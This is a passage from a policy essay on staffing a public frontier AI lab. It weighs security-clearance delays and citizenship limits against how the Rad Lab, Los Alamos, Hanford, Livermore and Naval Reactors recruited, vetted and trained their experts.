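The backlog is growing again. DCSA had 121,000 investigations pending in spring 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of the system. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a figure of over 152,000, up from 98,000 in January. The higher figure may include about 27,000 follow-up inquiries into people who already have clearances, which would explain most of the difference.

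AI might shorten the wait, and a DCSA official said it was already doing so (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But even if the investigation took no time, a Pentagon contractor's recruit would still wait about 146 days for a Top Secret clearance, because most of the delay is now in adjudication.

About 80% of the people the government vets can start work before the final decision, after a preliminary check that takes about 24 days for the most sensitive category of jobs. Passing this check doesn't give them access to classified information, which requires at least an interim clearance. Some agencies grant interim clearances while the investigation continues.

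### Who is eligible?

A 1995 executive order limits full clearances to US citizens. It lets an agency give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a particular project if the agency has compelling reasons and investigators can check the person's previous ten years. For non-citizens who work for Pentagon contractors, this access goes no higher than Secret.

The non-citizen also can't see anything the government would refuse to release to their own country. A British researcher might therefore see a good deal, but a Chinese researcher would see almost nothing. Wartime Los Alamos employed many foreign-born scientists, but a government AI lab today could not count on this exception for Chinese researchers, the largest group of foreign AI researchers.

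Citizens with foreign relatives can get clearances. Under guidelines that have applied across the government since 2017, adjudicators consider which country the relatives live in, what they do and how close they are to the applicant. They ask whether a foreign government could use those relatives to pressure the applicant, and weigh that against the applicant's ties to the United States. An American engineer whose parents work for a Chinese state university would find it harder to get a clearance than one with a cousin in Toronto.

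Dual nationality doesn't disqualify anyone by itself, but hiding it can. Current illegal drug use disqualifies a person by law. For past use, adjudicators look at how recent and frequent it was and whether it is likely to happen again. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the drug rules may disqualify or deter people from places like Silicon Valley, and suggests that agencies look back over fewer years or grant more waivers.

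Rejections are rare. According to NISPPAC, the head of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told its March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. But people who expect to fail often don't apply, and the reinvestigations cover people who had already been cleared once. Frontier researchers with close family in China would probably be rejected more often.

### How many frontier researchers are citizens?

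AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) repeats a widely quoted estimate that nearly 50% of top AI researchers come from China. The think tank MacroPolo based the estimate on researchers whose papers were accepted by a single conference, NeurIPS, in 2022. It treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

The country of a researcher's first degree is weak evidence of whether they could get a clearance. Someone who graduated in Beijing in 2005 may have become an American citizen since, while an Indian citizen with a first degree from MIT is counted as American. The sample also includes people who work in China and would never apply to an American lab. Among the top researchers at American institutions, MacroPolo found that 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States. The sample is also limited to people who published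 conference papers, and many of those who train frontier models no longer publish.

In July 2025, the investor Deedy Das posted an unofficial list of 44 members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. By his count, half came from China and three-quarters were first-generation immigrants. The list doesn't show how many had become citizens. The group was also unusual, because Meta had picked its members from the best-known researchers at other companies.

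A reasonable guess is that half of the illustrative lab's recruits would be citizens if it chose people purely for skill. That includes most of the 37% with American first degrees, who are presumably citizens, and some immigrants who have naturalised. The true share could easily be a third or two-thirds.

### How many of 300 recruits could start?

Suppose the lab has chosen its 300 core researchers and engineers, and all of them need Top Secret clearances. The number who could be doing classified work after a time *t* is:

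300 × *c* × *w* × *a* × *F*(*t*)

Here *c* is the share of researchers who are citizens, *w* is the share of those citizens willing to go through the clearance process, *a* is the share of applicants whom adjudicators approve, and *F*(*t*) is the share of cases that officials have finished by time *t*.

In the central case, half the recruits are citizens, 85% of those go through with it and adjudicators approve 90%. The 85% allows for people who object to the questions or get bored of waiting, and the 90% is lower than the usual 98% because more of these recruits would have foreign relatives. Officials finish 40% of cases within six months, 85% within 12 and 98% within 24, which is roughly consistent with the Pentagon contractors' average of 243 days. After a year the lab would have:

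300 × 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 98 people

Each of the other rows below changes one assumption. The row for faster processing assumes that officials finish 75% of cases within six months, 95% within 12 and 99% within 24. These percentages are a guess based on the Department of Energy's shorter average processing time.

| Assumption | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 46 | 98 | 112 |
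| All recruits are citizens | 92 | 195 | 225 |
| A third of recruits are citizens | 31 | 65 | 75 |
| Faster processing | 86 | 109 | 114 |
| Every citizen goes through with the process | 54 | 115 | 132 |
| Adjudicators approve only 70% | 36 | 76 | 87 |

Citizenship has the largest effect on how many researchers could get clearances. In the first six months, faster processing would help almost as much as hiring only citizens, but after two years it would add only two people, while hiring only citizens would add 113. Speeding up clearances would therefore help a lab open sooner without making it much bigger in the end.

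A lab could hire only citizens, but it would have fewer people to choose from. The lab would need 135 of the estimated 2,450 model-builders at OpenAI and Anthropic, or about 5.5%. If only half of those 2,450 are citizens, it would have to hire 11% of those eligible.

The shortage would be worse among the lab's 30 people who can plan a frontier run. In the central case, only about ten of them would have clearances after a year. To have 30 cleared by then, the lab would need to pick about 92 such people, or 46 if it considered only citizens. Finding 46 may be possible for a government willing to pay market rates, but 92 is close to a tenth of the world's supply, which is usually estimated at under 1,000.

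Waiting for clearances also costs money. If a contractor paid someone $695,000 a year, the most the government will normally reimburse, 243 days without useful work would cost about $460,000. The lab would need unclassified projects for recruits who are waiting, and should have them ready before it hires anyone.

The government should at least be able to handle the number of applications. Late in 2025, the Department of Energy's contractors received 2,741 initial Top Secret decisions in a single quarter, so 300 more would have added 11%. Officials could also process the lab's cases first, though they don't always manage this even for urgent work. CISA, the federal agency that defends civilian networks, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

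### Would an existing AI company do any better?

If OpenAI ran the lab, its staff would need the same clearances as anyone else doing the work. A Chinese citizen at OpenAI would be no more eligible than one at a university. If half of the 300 people OpenAI assigned to the lab were US citizens and none already had a clearance, the central estimate would still be 46 people cleared after six months and 98 after a year.

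An AI company would have a head start if many of the people who build its models already had clearances. Several companies put models on the Pentagon's classified networks in 2026, so they or their partners must have some cleared staff. But the people who install and troubleshoot a model are not the ones who train it, so there may be few cleared people who can plan a training run.

Researchers can also take their clearances with them when they leave a company. In spring 2026, officials took about two days to accept an existing clearance when someone changed jobs within the Pentagon's system, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Moving to the Department of Energy could take longer, because some projects there require an additional review. Still, a public lab that hired a cleared researcher from Anthropic would get most of the benefit of the clearance, and Anthropic would lose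 it.

Secure buildings may cause longer delays than clearances. NISPPAC's minutes record complaints that accrediting a site can take 12 to 18 months, longer than the average Top Secret clearance, because of a backlog at one organisation. Existing public laboratories have an advantage over the AI companies in both buildings and cleared staff. Los Alamos has secure buildings and thousands of cleared staff, and Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, a supercomputer with about 44,000 AMD chips, already does classified work. That work is mainly on nuclear weapons, so an AI lab would still need a large cluster of its own, but it could put the cluster on a site that already has guards and security officers.

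The operator also needs official approval as an organisation, and the government examines its foreign owners and business agreements. Contractors at the March meeting complained that collecting the information for one question on the form takes months. A company with investors and customers all over the world would have more to disclose than a new American nonprofit. Universities complain that officials assess them as though they were companies.

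An AI company might start faster if it had cleared model-builders to spare, and so might a university that already runs a national laboratory, because it has the site. Neither has an obvious advantage overall. Any operator would have to replace the half of its recruits who aren't citizens or find them other work.

### Could most of the work stay unclassified?

Many of the lab's staff would never need to handle secrets. They could work in an ordinary office, collecting public text, testing data mixtures on small models, writing code for the chips and building practice environments for reinforcement learning. A smaller group with clearances could train the model on classified documents and test it for abilities such as finding flaws in an adversary's software.

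Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting model weights, made a similar point to AI Frontiers. The report sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best-resourced spy agencies. Even at that level, Nevo said, most work at a lab would not require direct access to the full model's weights. Only small groups would have to work under the strictest conditions.

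If the illustrative lab needed 100 cleared people instead of 300, the central case would give it 98 after a year. The other 202 recruits could do unclassified work whatever their nationality. A contractor could hire noncitizens more easily than a government-operated lab could, because the civil service normally hires only citizens. The lab would still have to make sure that enough of the 100 knew how to manage a training run, because only about ten of its planners would have clearances.

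Splitting the work would slow the lab down. When the classified model failed at a task, an uncleared researcher couldn't read the attempt to see why. A cleared colleague would have to reproduce the problem with harmless data, and any new code would have to pass security checks before it reached the classified network. If each round of experiments normally took a month and this added a week, the lab would complete just under 10 rounds a year instead of 12. The essay by jhallard strongly emphasizes this kind of speed, so the loss could matter more than it seems.

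The lab would also need two sets of computers. If it did the pretraining on the unclassified side, the classified side could be much smaller, since adapting a pretrained model usually takes far less computing than training one from scratch. But a spy could then steal the pretrained model without access to the classified network. A large model fits into a few terabytes, and a rival that copied it would save the cost of the training run and could do the post-training itself.

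Foreign spies are already interested in such models. In July 2026, former officials told Congress that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The lab could protect unclassified weights by limiting who can copy them and requiring two people to approve each transfer. The NSA introduced a similar rule for sensitive data after Edward Snowden's leaks, as Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers. These measures would make theft harder, but uncleared staff would still know how the model was built and could take that knowledge to another employer or country.

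Whether the split is worth these drawbacks depends on what the government wants to keep secret. If it wants a model that can analyse intelligence reports, the secrets are mostly in the reports, so it can train the model as unclassified work and adapt it in a classified setting. If it wants to keep China from obtaining an unusually capable model, it must keep the weights and training methods secret too. Far more of the staff would then need clearances, and the lab could not hire most of the foreign researchers it might otherwise have recruited.

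## How did wartime governments staff new laboratories in months?

In the winter of 1940–41, the American government went from approving a contract for a secret radar laboratory to having a working radar in 71 days. A Pentagon contractor's recruit now waits more than three times as long for a Top Secret clearance.

The laboratory was the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, or Rad Lab. Later in the war the government set up Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, and Hanford, the plant in Washington State that made plutonium for it. All three were new, secret and publicly funded. The government chose universities to run the two laboratories and the chemical company DuPont to run Hanford, so comparing them helps explain when a government needs a company.

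| | Rad Lab | Los Alamos | Hanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | MIT | University of California | DuPont |
| Start | Contract approved, October 1940 | First scientists arrive, March 1943 | Search for a site, December 1942 |
| Growth | About 30 physicists in December 1940; over 1,000 people by the end of 1942; 3,897 in August 1945 | About 560 people in November 1943; 1,100 in August 1944; 2,231 in May 1945 | About 45,000 construction workers at the peak in mid-1944 |
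| First working result | Radar echoes from buildings, January 1941 | Atomic explosion, July 1945 | Reactor starts, September 1944 |
| Time taken | 10 weeks | 28 months | 21 months |

The American Institute of Physics gives figures for the Rad Lab in 1940 and 1945 that are close to these. The 1942 figure comes from *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Safekipedia. Fewer than a third of the people at the lab in 1945 were scientists or engineers.

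The best source for Los Alamos is the official history, Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, which gives the total workforce for May 1945 and a doubling time of about nine months. The two earlier figures in the table are estimates worked back from that total. Nobody had planned for such growth. The first estimate was 30 scientists, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, and the first buildings were for about 100 scientists plus support staff.

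The times in the last row are for different achievements. The first radar at MIT was a rooftop experiment with two bulky antennas, one to send pulses and one to receive echoes. It would have been useless in an aircraft. The team had a single-antenna version six days later, and by the end of March a radar in a bomber could detect surfaced submarines three miles away. But the gun-aiming radar that the laboratory began that spring did not reach combat until 1944. A new AI lab could likewise train a small model within weeks and still be years away from a frontier model.

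Los Alamos spent some of the 28 months waiting for plutonium, which did not arrive from Hanford in large quantities until April 1945. More scientists in 1943 would not have shortened that wait. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, also had to reorganise it in August 1944, after measurements showed that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium.

### Where did the scientists come from?

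In 1940 hardly any Americans had useful experience with microwave radar. Its short waves allow an antenna small enough for an aircraft, but no American device could produce them with enough power. That September, British scientists brought the cavity magnetron to Washington. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the alternatives.

To build a radar around it, the government recruited physicists who had worked on particle accelerators, which use similar high-frequency electronics. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented one type of accelerator at Berkeley, knew most of them and persuaded many to join. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the core staff signed up in late October at a Boston conference attended by about 600 physicists.

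Professors then brought in their students and former students. Louis Moose had only a bachelor's degree and a year of teaching experience when a Berkeley professor recruited him in 1941, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*. By the war's end, the Rad Lab had staff from 69 universities and colleges. DeepSeek similarly started with people who had done related work but had never trained a leading language model.

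Los Alamos was harder to staff because most of the country's physicists were already doing war work. Oppenheimer began with university groups that were already studying the bomb under him. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, helped get others released from military research. The government also took staff from another secret laboratory, the Rad Lab. Robert Bacher and Hans Bethe came from there, but its head of research, Isidor Rabi, refused to leave and became a consultant instead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

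Many recruits came as complete groups and brought their equipment. A team from Princeton went to Harvard, learned to run its cyclotron, took the machine apart and shipped it to New Mexico. Hawkins and colleagues write that such equipment let work start much earlier. This is good evidence for recruiting whole teams to a public AI lab, although a team from OpenAI could not bring its chips or code.

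To help newcomers to Los Alamos catch up quickly, the physicist Robert Serber gave a short course of lectures in April 1943 on what was known about the bomb. The staff then spent two weeks planning experiments. Serber's estimates of how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need turned out to be about right. A public AI lab would find it harder to offer such a course, because the leading companies publish little about their methods and their former employees may have promised to keep those methods secret.

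Los Alamos's worst shortages were of junior scientists and skilled technicians, and secrecy prevented the laboratory from sending recruiters to universities to look for them. Senior scientists were easier to find because they usually knew someone at the laboratory already, and many were keen to join. A lack of housing made the shortages worse, and at one point managers offered machinists a bonus to come without their families.

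The army filled much of the gap with soldiers. By May 1945, 1,055 of the 2,231 people at Los Alamos, or 47%, were enlisted men in a unit for technical staff. About 29% of them had college degrees. Some were already working at Los Alamos as civilians when the War Department ended draft deferments for its contractors' employees under 22. The army drafted them and sent them back.

### Who employed them, and what did they earn?

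Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, offered to host the radar laboratory. But according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's new defence research committee, and two colleagues pressed for a university instead. The committee had no authority to run a laboratory itself, so it gave MIT a contract.

At the Radiation Laboratory, MIT managed buildings, security and accounts, while the scientists directed the research. The laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, who had come from the University of Rochester, called it a "quasi-governmental agency" in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* (1946). Bell Labs and other companies still had a large role. They sat on the committee that oversaw the work, supplied parts and manufactured most of the radar sets.

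The University of California had even less control over Los Alamos. It employed the civilian staff and handled purchasing, but for security reasons its officials could not join discussions of technical or administrative policy. Oppenheimer ran the laboratory and reported to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the atomic project. An operator can therefore employ experts without much expertise of its own, as long as someone else is competent to direct them.

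Groves originally wanted to make the scientists army officers once the dangerous work on the bomb began. When Bacher accepted a job, he also handed in his resignation, to take effect if the army took over the laboratory, according to Sciencemadness' *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. Groves never carried out the plan.

Los Alamos paid some civilian scientists on a government scale based on their degrees and how long ago they had earned them. It paid the rest under a "no loss no gain" rule, which matched their previous salary. Because universities usually paid professors for ten months of the year, the laboratory multiplied their salaries by 12/10. A professor who had earned $4,000 would get $4,800 a year ($400 a month), roughly $90,000 a year in today's money. Anyone who earned more than $400 a month had little hope of a raise until 1945.

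These rules caused a lot of resentment. Scientists from industry earned more than those from universities. The laboratory had to pay technicians at market rates, so some earned more than the young physicists they worked for. Officials didn't approve a policy on raises until February 1944, partly because the officer who had to agree to it was in Los Angeles. Hawkins and colleagues call pay the personnel office's greatest difficulty. The Rad Lab had similar disputes, and its managers introduced merit raises in 1942 because they feared morale would collapse.

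DuPont's engineers remained DuPont employees. The government covered the company's costs, including wages, and paid it a fee of one dollar. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, DuPont accepted these terms because people had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. DuPont also promised to stay out of the bomb business afterwards, but no company that sells AI models would agree to stay out of the AI business.

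### How did the government vet them?

The Rad Lab's first recruits had to sign secrecy agreements before they learned what the work was. At Los Alamos, an intelligence officer arranged formal clearances, but these took so long that in September 1943 the laboratory began to supplement them by having members vouch for one another's loyalty. David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime part of the official history, was in charge of security for the civilian staff.

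Oppenheimer and the army also compromised on secrecy. The army would normally have told each scientist only what their own task required. The scientists thought this would cripple the research, so the army let them talk freely inside the laboratory and cut them off from the outside world instead. Anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend a weekly meeting about the laboratory's progress. But guards patrolled the fences, censors read the mail, and until the autumn of 1944 staff could not travel far or see outside friends without a special reason.

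Under the same arrangement, a public AI lab would not have to apply a need-to-know rule to every experiment. But few researchers today would accept censors and a ban on seeing their friends, especially when they could work for Anthropic in San Francisco.

Foreign-born scientists did some of the most important work. Bethe had left Nazi Germany, and Edward Teller was born in Hungary. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when his team in Chicago started the world's first nuclear reactor. A British mission brought about 20 scientists to Los Alamos, including refugees from Germany and Austria. Under today's rules, non-citizens normally could not get the clearances such work would need.

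One member of the British mission, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. So did Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both born in New York. Hiring only American citizens would have kept out one of these three spies, along with several of the project's best physicists. But Fuchs gave away a great deal, which shows how much harm one badly vetted person could do in a laboratory where colleagues talked freely.

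Trust mattered less at Hanford because most of its construction workers never learned what they were building. DuPont recruited them from across the country. According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, about 14% were African American men, though few Black people had lived in the rural region before.

### Why did Groves choose DuPont for Hanford?

A few hundred physicists were enough to design a bomb but not to build Hanford, the site that produced plutonium for it. Making plutonium in quantity required reactors on a scale nobody had built before, and chemical plants that workers could run by remote control because the material was too radioactive to approach. Builders had to put up all of this in empty desert, along with housing for tens of thousands of people, while scientists were still settling the design.

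DuPont had done similar work before. During the First World War it built an explosives plant in Tennessee, along with a town of 3,867 buildings for 30,000 workers, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's office for technical information. More recently, it had learned to make nylon in a continuous process, with raw materials going in at one end and the product coming out at the other. It also had a permanent engineering department. Tom Gary, who headed the design division, told the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project that his staff did "every bit of Hanford design".

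DuPont knew almost nothing about reactors, and in the autumn of 1942 it thought the chances of producing plutonium by 1945 were low, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014). It learned the physics from the University of Chicago. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's account of the project, describes how DuPont lent technical staff to Chicago and to a pilot plant in Tennessee. These staff shared their industrial experience with the scientists and learned what they would need for Hanford.

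DuPont's caution soon proved useful at Hanford, where the first reactor shut down within days of starting in September 1944. The reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs the neutrons needed to keep it going. Fermi and John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist working with DuPont, identified the cause. The reactor needed more fuel to overcome the xenon, and it could hold more because DuPont had built it with 504 more fuel tubes than the original plan required. The historian Robert Norris said in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Robert S. Norris Interview* that the plutonium would have been late if DuPont had built a smaller reactor, as many people had wanted.

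Groves hired DuPont for its experience of large projects, and DuPont got the specialist knowledge from a university. DuPont had no secret know-how about plutonium, so this example only weakly supports the view that a government must hire an existing AI company for its secret know-how. It better supports jhallard's argument that a practised organisation can do things that a collection of talented individuals cannot.

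Los Alamos's staff were mainly physicists, but after the reorganisation of 1944 the laboratory also needed people who understood explosives, manufacturing and procurement. It hired Hartley Rowe, an engineer from the United Fruit Company, to help turn experimental devices into products, and brought in a group at the California Institute of Technology that had just finished developing rockets. A laboratory can add industrial skills as it goes along, but Groves could not have waited for one to develop the capabilities of a company like DuPont.

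### Is frontier training more like Los Alamos or Hanford?

Training a frontier model resembles Hanford in its scale and in the cost of mistakes. The small models a lab trains before a full-size run serve much the same purpose as DuPont's pilot plant. Preventing an expensive failure during the run takes spare capacity, good records and people who know exactly who should do what.

Post-training needs its own process for producing practice tasks and marking schemes. A company that has done all this several times will have better routines than a new group, even if the new group is cleverer. On this view, a public lab would need an experienced organisation, and only AI companies have direct experience.

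Yet other companies do most of the kind of work that made Hanford a job for industry. Nvidia designs the chips, other firms manufacture them, and construction companies build the data centres. The AI lab's own staff mostly do research, and much of it changes direction from week to week. With 1,000 people, the illustrative lab would be about as big as the Rad Lab at the end of 1942 or Los Alamos in the summer of 1944.

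An AI lab also avoids the manufacturing problem that slowed the Rad Lab. Before factories could make a radar that worked in the laboratory, manufacturers had to learn microwave techniques and redesign the equipment, often with help from the laboratory's staff. A trained model is already the finished product and costs almost nothing to copy. Serving it to millions of people takes a lot of engineering, but a public lab with a few thousand government users would need much less.

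The research side of frontier training therefore looks more like Los Alamos, while the data centre looks more like Hanford. A government could divide the work as Groves did, with a university or nonprofit running the lab and a large engineering firm building the site. The firm would not need experience training models, just as DuPont did not need experience building reactors.

But the division would be less tidy than in the 1940s. Hanford could send finished plutonium to Los Alamos, so the bomb designers did not have to help run the reactors. AI researchers constantly change the software that runs on the chips, so they need to be on the same team as the engineers who keep the chips working together. A public lab could recruit a few such engineers from the AI companies and have them train others from the national supercomputing centres, much as DuPont's staff learned from the physicists in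 Chicago. That would take time, so a government that wanted a frontier model within a year would have a stronger reason to hire a company that already had a team.

### What has changed since the 1940s?

When the government set up the Rad Lab, most of the physicists it wanted were at universities. A university could lend a professor for the war and expect to get him back. But companies now make more than 90% of notable AI models, and if Google lent its best researchers to a public lab, it might fall behind OpenAI while they were away.

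The war gave people a strong reason to accept hardship. Most of the staff at Los Alamos had come believing that Germany might build a bomb first, and President Roosevelt wrote to them in June 1943 to thank them for their sacrifices. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) calls the war one of the most acute emergencies in American history. Many AI researchers think their technology is that important, but they disagree about whether a government should be building it.

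The government also had powers over people and supplies that it lacks in peacetime. It could draft a young chemist and send him to Los Alamos, move a physicist from one military project to another, or send a cargo plane to fetch an urgently needed part. Without the draft, Los Alamos would have had to find about a thousand more civilians when it could hardly house the ones it had. A peacetime government could still give its own lab priority for chips, at least if Congress agreed, but it could not order anyone to work there.

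Pay would be the most obvious difference today. In the 1940s, no private employer was offering physicists very high salaries, and federal controls limited wages across the economy, so matching a professor's old salary was usually enough. Matching the old salary of the average recruit from OpenAI would now mean paying about $1.8 million a year. Far smaller differences in pay caused bitter arguments at the wartime laboratories.

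A new AI lab would also have more catching up to do than the wartime laboratories did. In 1940 no American company had a working microwave radar to sell, and in 1943 nobody had built an atomic bomb. The physicists who joined them were inexperienced, but so was everyone else. A public AI lab would start behind several companies that release better models every few months, so even an excellent staff might not reach the frontier in two years.

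The wartime arrangements were easier to set up because they were temporary. Professors could accept a modest salary and unusual living conditions for a few years if they had a university job to return to. When the Rad Lab closed at the end of 1945, most of its staff went back to universities. General Electric soon replaced DuPont at Hanford, according to *Trajectories of Risk*. A government that wanted to stay at the frontier of AI would have to keep its experts for much longer.

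## How have permanent public labs trained and kept their own experts?

To keep its experts longer than the wartime laboratories did, a public AI lab would need a regular way to recruit, train and retain them.

American public institutions have developed their own experts before. A nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, started in 1952 with young physicists who had never designed a bomb. The navy's reactor programme taught engineers to direct the work of two large companies. NASA, the space agency, inherited experienced engineers but spent most of its money on contractors. The National Security Agency (NSA) taught mathematicians to make and break codes, a subject that hardly any university covered.

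### Livermore began with novices

Of the four labs, Livermore most resembles a public AI lab staffed without the existing AI companies, because its staff were newcomers trying to match an established leader. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller campaigned for a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, resisted until early 1952, when Ernest Lawrence made it a cheap offer. His laboratory at Berkeley already had the use of an old naval air station at Livermore and could supply a group of promising young physicists (Hacker, *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, 1993).

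These physicists had some experience with bombs. In 1951, 54 people from Berkeley planned and ran an experiment to measure the temperature inside a test explosion in the Pacific. They learned how to observe a nuclear explosion, which is a different skill from designing a bomb. Herbert York, one of the experiment's two leaders, took charge of the new laboratory at about 30. The University of California operated the laboratory, as it did Los Alamos.

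York's first formal plan gave the Livermore laboratory a staff of 81. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 people, about 50 of whom were still working in Berkeley. It had 300 by the end of 1952, 1,000 after a year of operation and 3,100 within five years, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history. York found many of the early recruits through connections at Berkeley.

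The first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were embarrassing failures. The first explosion was so weak that it left more than half of the 300-foot steel test tower standing. Advocates of a second laboratory had argued that the weapons programme needed fresh thinking, so the director of Los Alamos asked, "Where are the new ideas?", according to Physics and History's *Koon* (2020). The third failure, a hydrogen bomb test called Koon, came a year later.

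| Time since opening | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 months | The first two tests fail |
| 19 months | Koon produces about a tenth of the expected energy |
| About 2½ years | First successful fission designs |
| Under 4 years | First successful hydrogen bomb designs |
| Nearly 5 years | The navy chooses Livermore to design the warhead for its Polaris submarine missile |
| Nearly 8 years | The navy receives the first 16 Polaris warheads |
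| About 17 years | Most warheads in the American strategic stockpile are Livermore designs |

Most of these dates come from Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), which describes Livermore as relatively marginal until the mid-1950s. By these dates, a well-funded laboratory of novices needed two and a half years to produce something that worked and about five to win an important job from its rival. The Polaris warhead was far smaller than earlier warheads of similar power, but it later had serious reliability problems, so its delivery date slightly overstates how quickly the laboratory succeeded.

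Inexperience was only one reason for Livermore's slow start. Its designers also chose risky designs. Sybil Francis's thesis *Warhead politics* points to an informal rule against duplicating Los Alamos's work, which would have pushed Livermore towards ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. A public AI lab could avoid some of these failures by copying established methods first, as DeepSeek did.

After Koon, two young group leaders, Harold Brown and John Foster, told their colleagues they were abandoning the line of research Teller had set. Brown reviewed the results of the 1954 test series and concluded that Los Alamos knew very well how to design hydrogen bombs, according to Physics and History's *Harold Brown and the Linda* (2020). Livermore also began asking people who had not helped plan a test to raise every objection they could think of beforehand. One of the founders, apparently Teller,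 recalled in a Web of Stories interview that no later test failed, but he dates the Pacific failure to 1952, two years too early, so his recollection is not very reliable.

Livermore could learn from Los Alamos because both laboratories belonged to the same government. OpenAI and Google would have no reason to show a public lab the records of their failed training runs, so its staff would have to repeat many of the same mistakes. They could find those mistakes sooner than Livermore did, because an AI lab can train small models every day, while Livermore had to wait for the next test series to find out whether a design worked.

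Livermore's sponsor was also patient. Hacker found that the early failures hardly affected the laboratory's growth. The staff soon numbered well over 1,000, and the budget doubled in a year to $14 million. While the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961, the laboratory added another thousand people. Records of how many left are harder to find, but some of the novices stayed, including Brown and Foster, who each went on to direct the laboratory. Congress seems unlikely to give a public AI lab more money if its first three models fail.

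### Naval Reactors taught engineers to direct companies

In 1946 the navy sent a group led by Captain Hyman Rickover to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about nuclear reactors. The group consisted of five officers and three civilians, according to the Naval Submarine League. By early 1949 Rickover ran an office, later called Naval Reactors, that belonged to both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. Its job was to put a reactor in a submarine, although none of the officials responsible had ever designed one.

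Westinghouse ran the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, and General Electric ran the Knolls laboratory in New York State. These two laboratories did the detailed work. Naval Reactors is therefore a mixed case for the staffing question, because the government had its own experts but most of the people who designed the reactors worked for a contractor. Unlike OpenAI, however, Westinghouse was new to its field. It had never built a reactor, and it got much of its early knowledge from Argonne, a government laboratory that had designed at least six.

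Rickover began by making the staff teach themselves. Three of them had a study plan of 854 hours, which took about a year at 16 hours a week on top of their jobs. Rickover then arranged a graduate course at MIT, which started in June 1949, and a one-year school at Oak Ridge, which opened in March 1950 with about 20 students. In its first six years the Oak Ridge school trained 34 people for Rickover's headquarters, 22 for other navy offices and shipyards, and 60 engineers for contractors. The first submarine reactor was running on land by 1953, seven years after the group went to Oak Ridge.

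At first Rickover recruited experienced naval engineers and people from the national laboratories. The supply of volunteers from the navy's engineering course at MIT fell sharply around 1960, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, a recollection by a former deputy manager. Rickover turned to new graduates and considered only those in the top tenth of their class. Three senior staff interviewed each candidate separately and wrote down their opinions before comparing notes. Rickover then interviewed the candidate himself. Candidates might have to solve a calculus problem or talk about their hobbies.

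By the 1960s, Naval Reactors headquarters had almost stopped hiring experienced outsiders, according to *Naval Reactors (NR)*, a paper by Krahn, one of its former engineers. Krahn thinks this is the right policy for an organisation that is already strong, because it can then train each generation in its own standards. But Naval Reactors had been operating for more than ten years when it adopted the policy. A new AI lab that refused experienced recruits from the start would have nobody to teach the graduates it hired.

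Recruits still spend most of their first year or so in training. After a five-week course for new officers, they get nine weeks of instruction at headquarters and two at a training reactor, according to the U.S. Navy's *Naval Reactors Engineer*. They then spend five or six months at a school at Bettis, where laboratory staff have traditionally done most of the teaching. In Krahn's time, the course ended with a project to design a reactor that would shut down safely even if one of its control rods stuck. Recruits then spent several weeks at a working reactor and a shipyard.

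The groups can be very small. *Shipyard hosts Naval Reactors employees during two-week orientation program for new engineers* (Maxfield, 2024) describes a visit by five engineers who had just finished at Bettis. A public AI lab could train groups this size without a large teaching staff and set a comparable final project, such as planning and training a small model from raw data.

New engineers sign up for five years. Most then leave the navy but stay at Naval Reactors as civilian employees, according to Naval Reactors (2016). This arrangement began as a way round the navy's promotion system, which expected officers to change jobs every three or four years. Rickover thought that was too short to master anything nuclear, so he kept getting officers' postings extended, which ruined their chances of promotion. Many resigned their commissions and carried on with the same work as civilians. Rickover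 set the example by running the programme until 1982.

These engineers provided what Krahn calls "technical direction". They set standards for the contractors, approved detailed specifications and stationed representatives at each site. Rickover also read a pink carbon copy of everything the headquarters typists produced, including drafts, and sent back rude comments. The headquarters had no drawing boards or test equipment. Krahn argues that its engineers still had to be as good as the contractors' best people, or the government would have had to accept whatever the contractors proposed.

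Other companies have since replaced Westinghouse and General Electric at both laboratories, but Naval Reactors still directs the work. The current operator also trains its own staff. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Nuclear Operations Program* describes one of its programmes for engineers, which lasts 15 months and begins with six months at the navy's nuclear power school.

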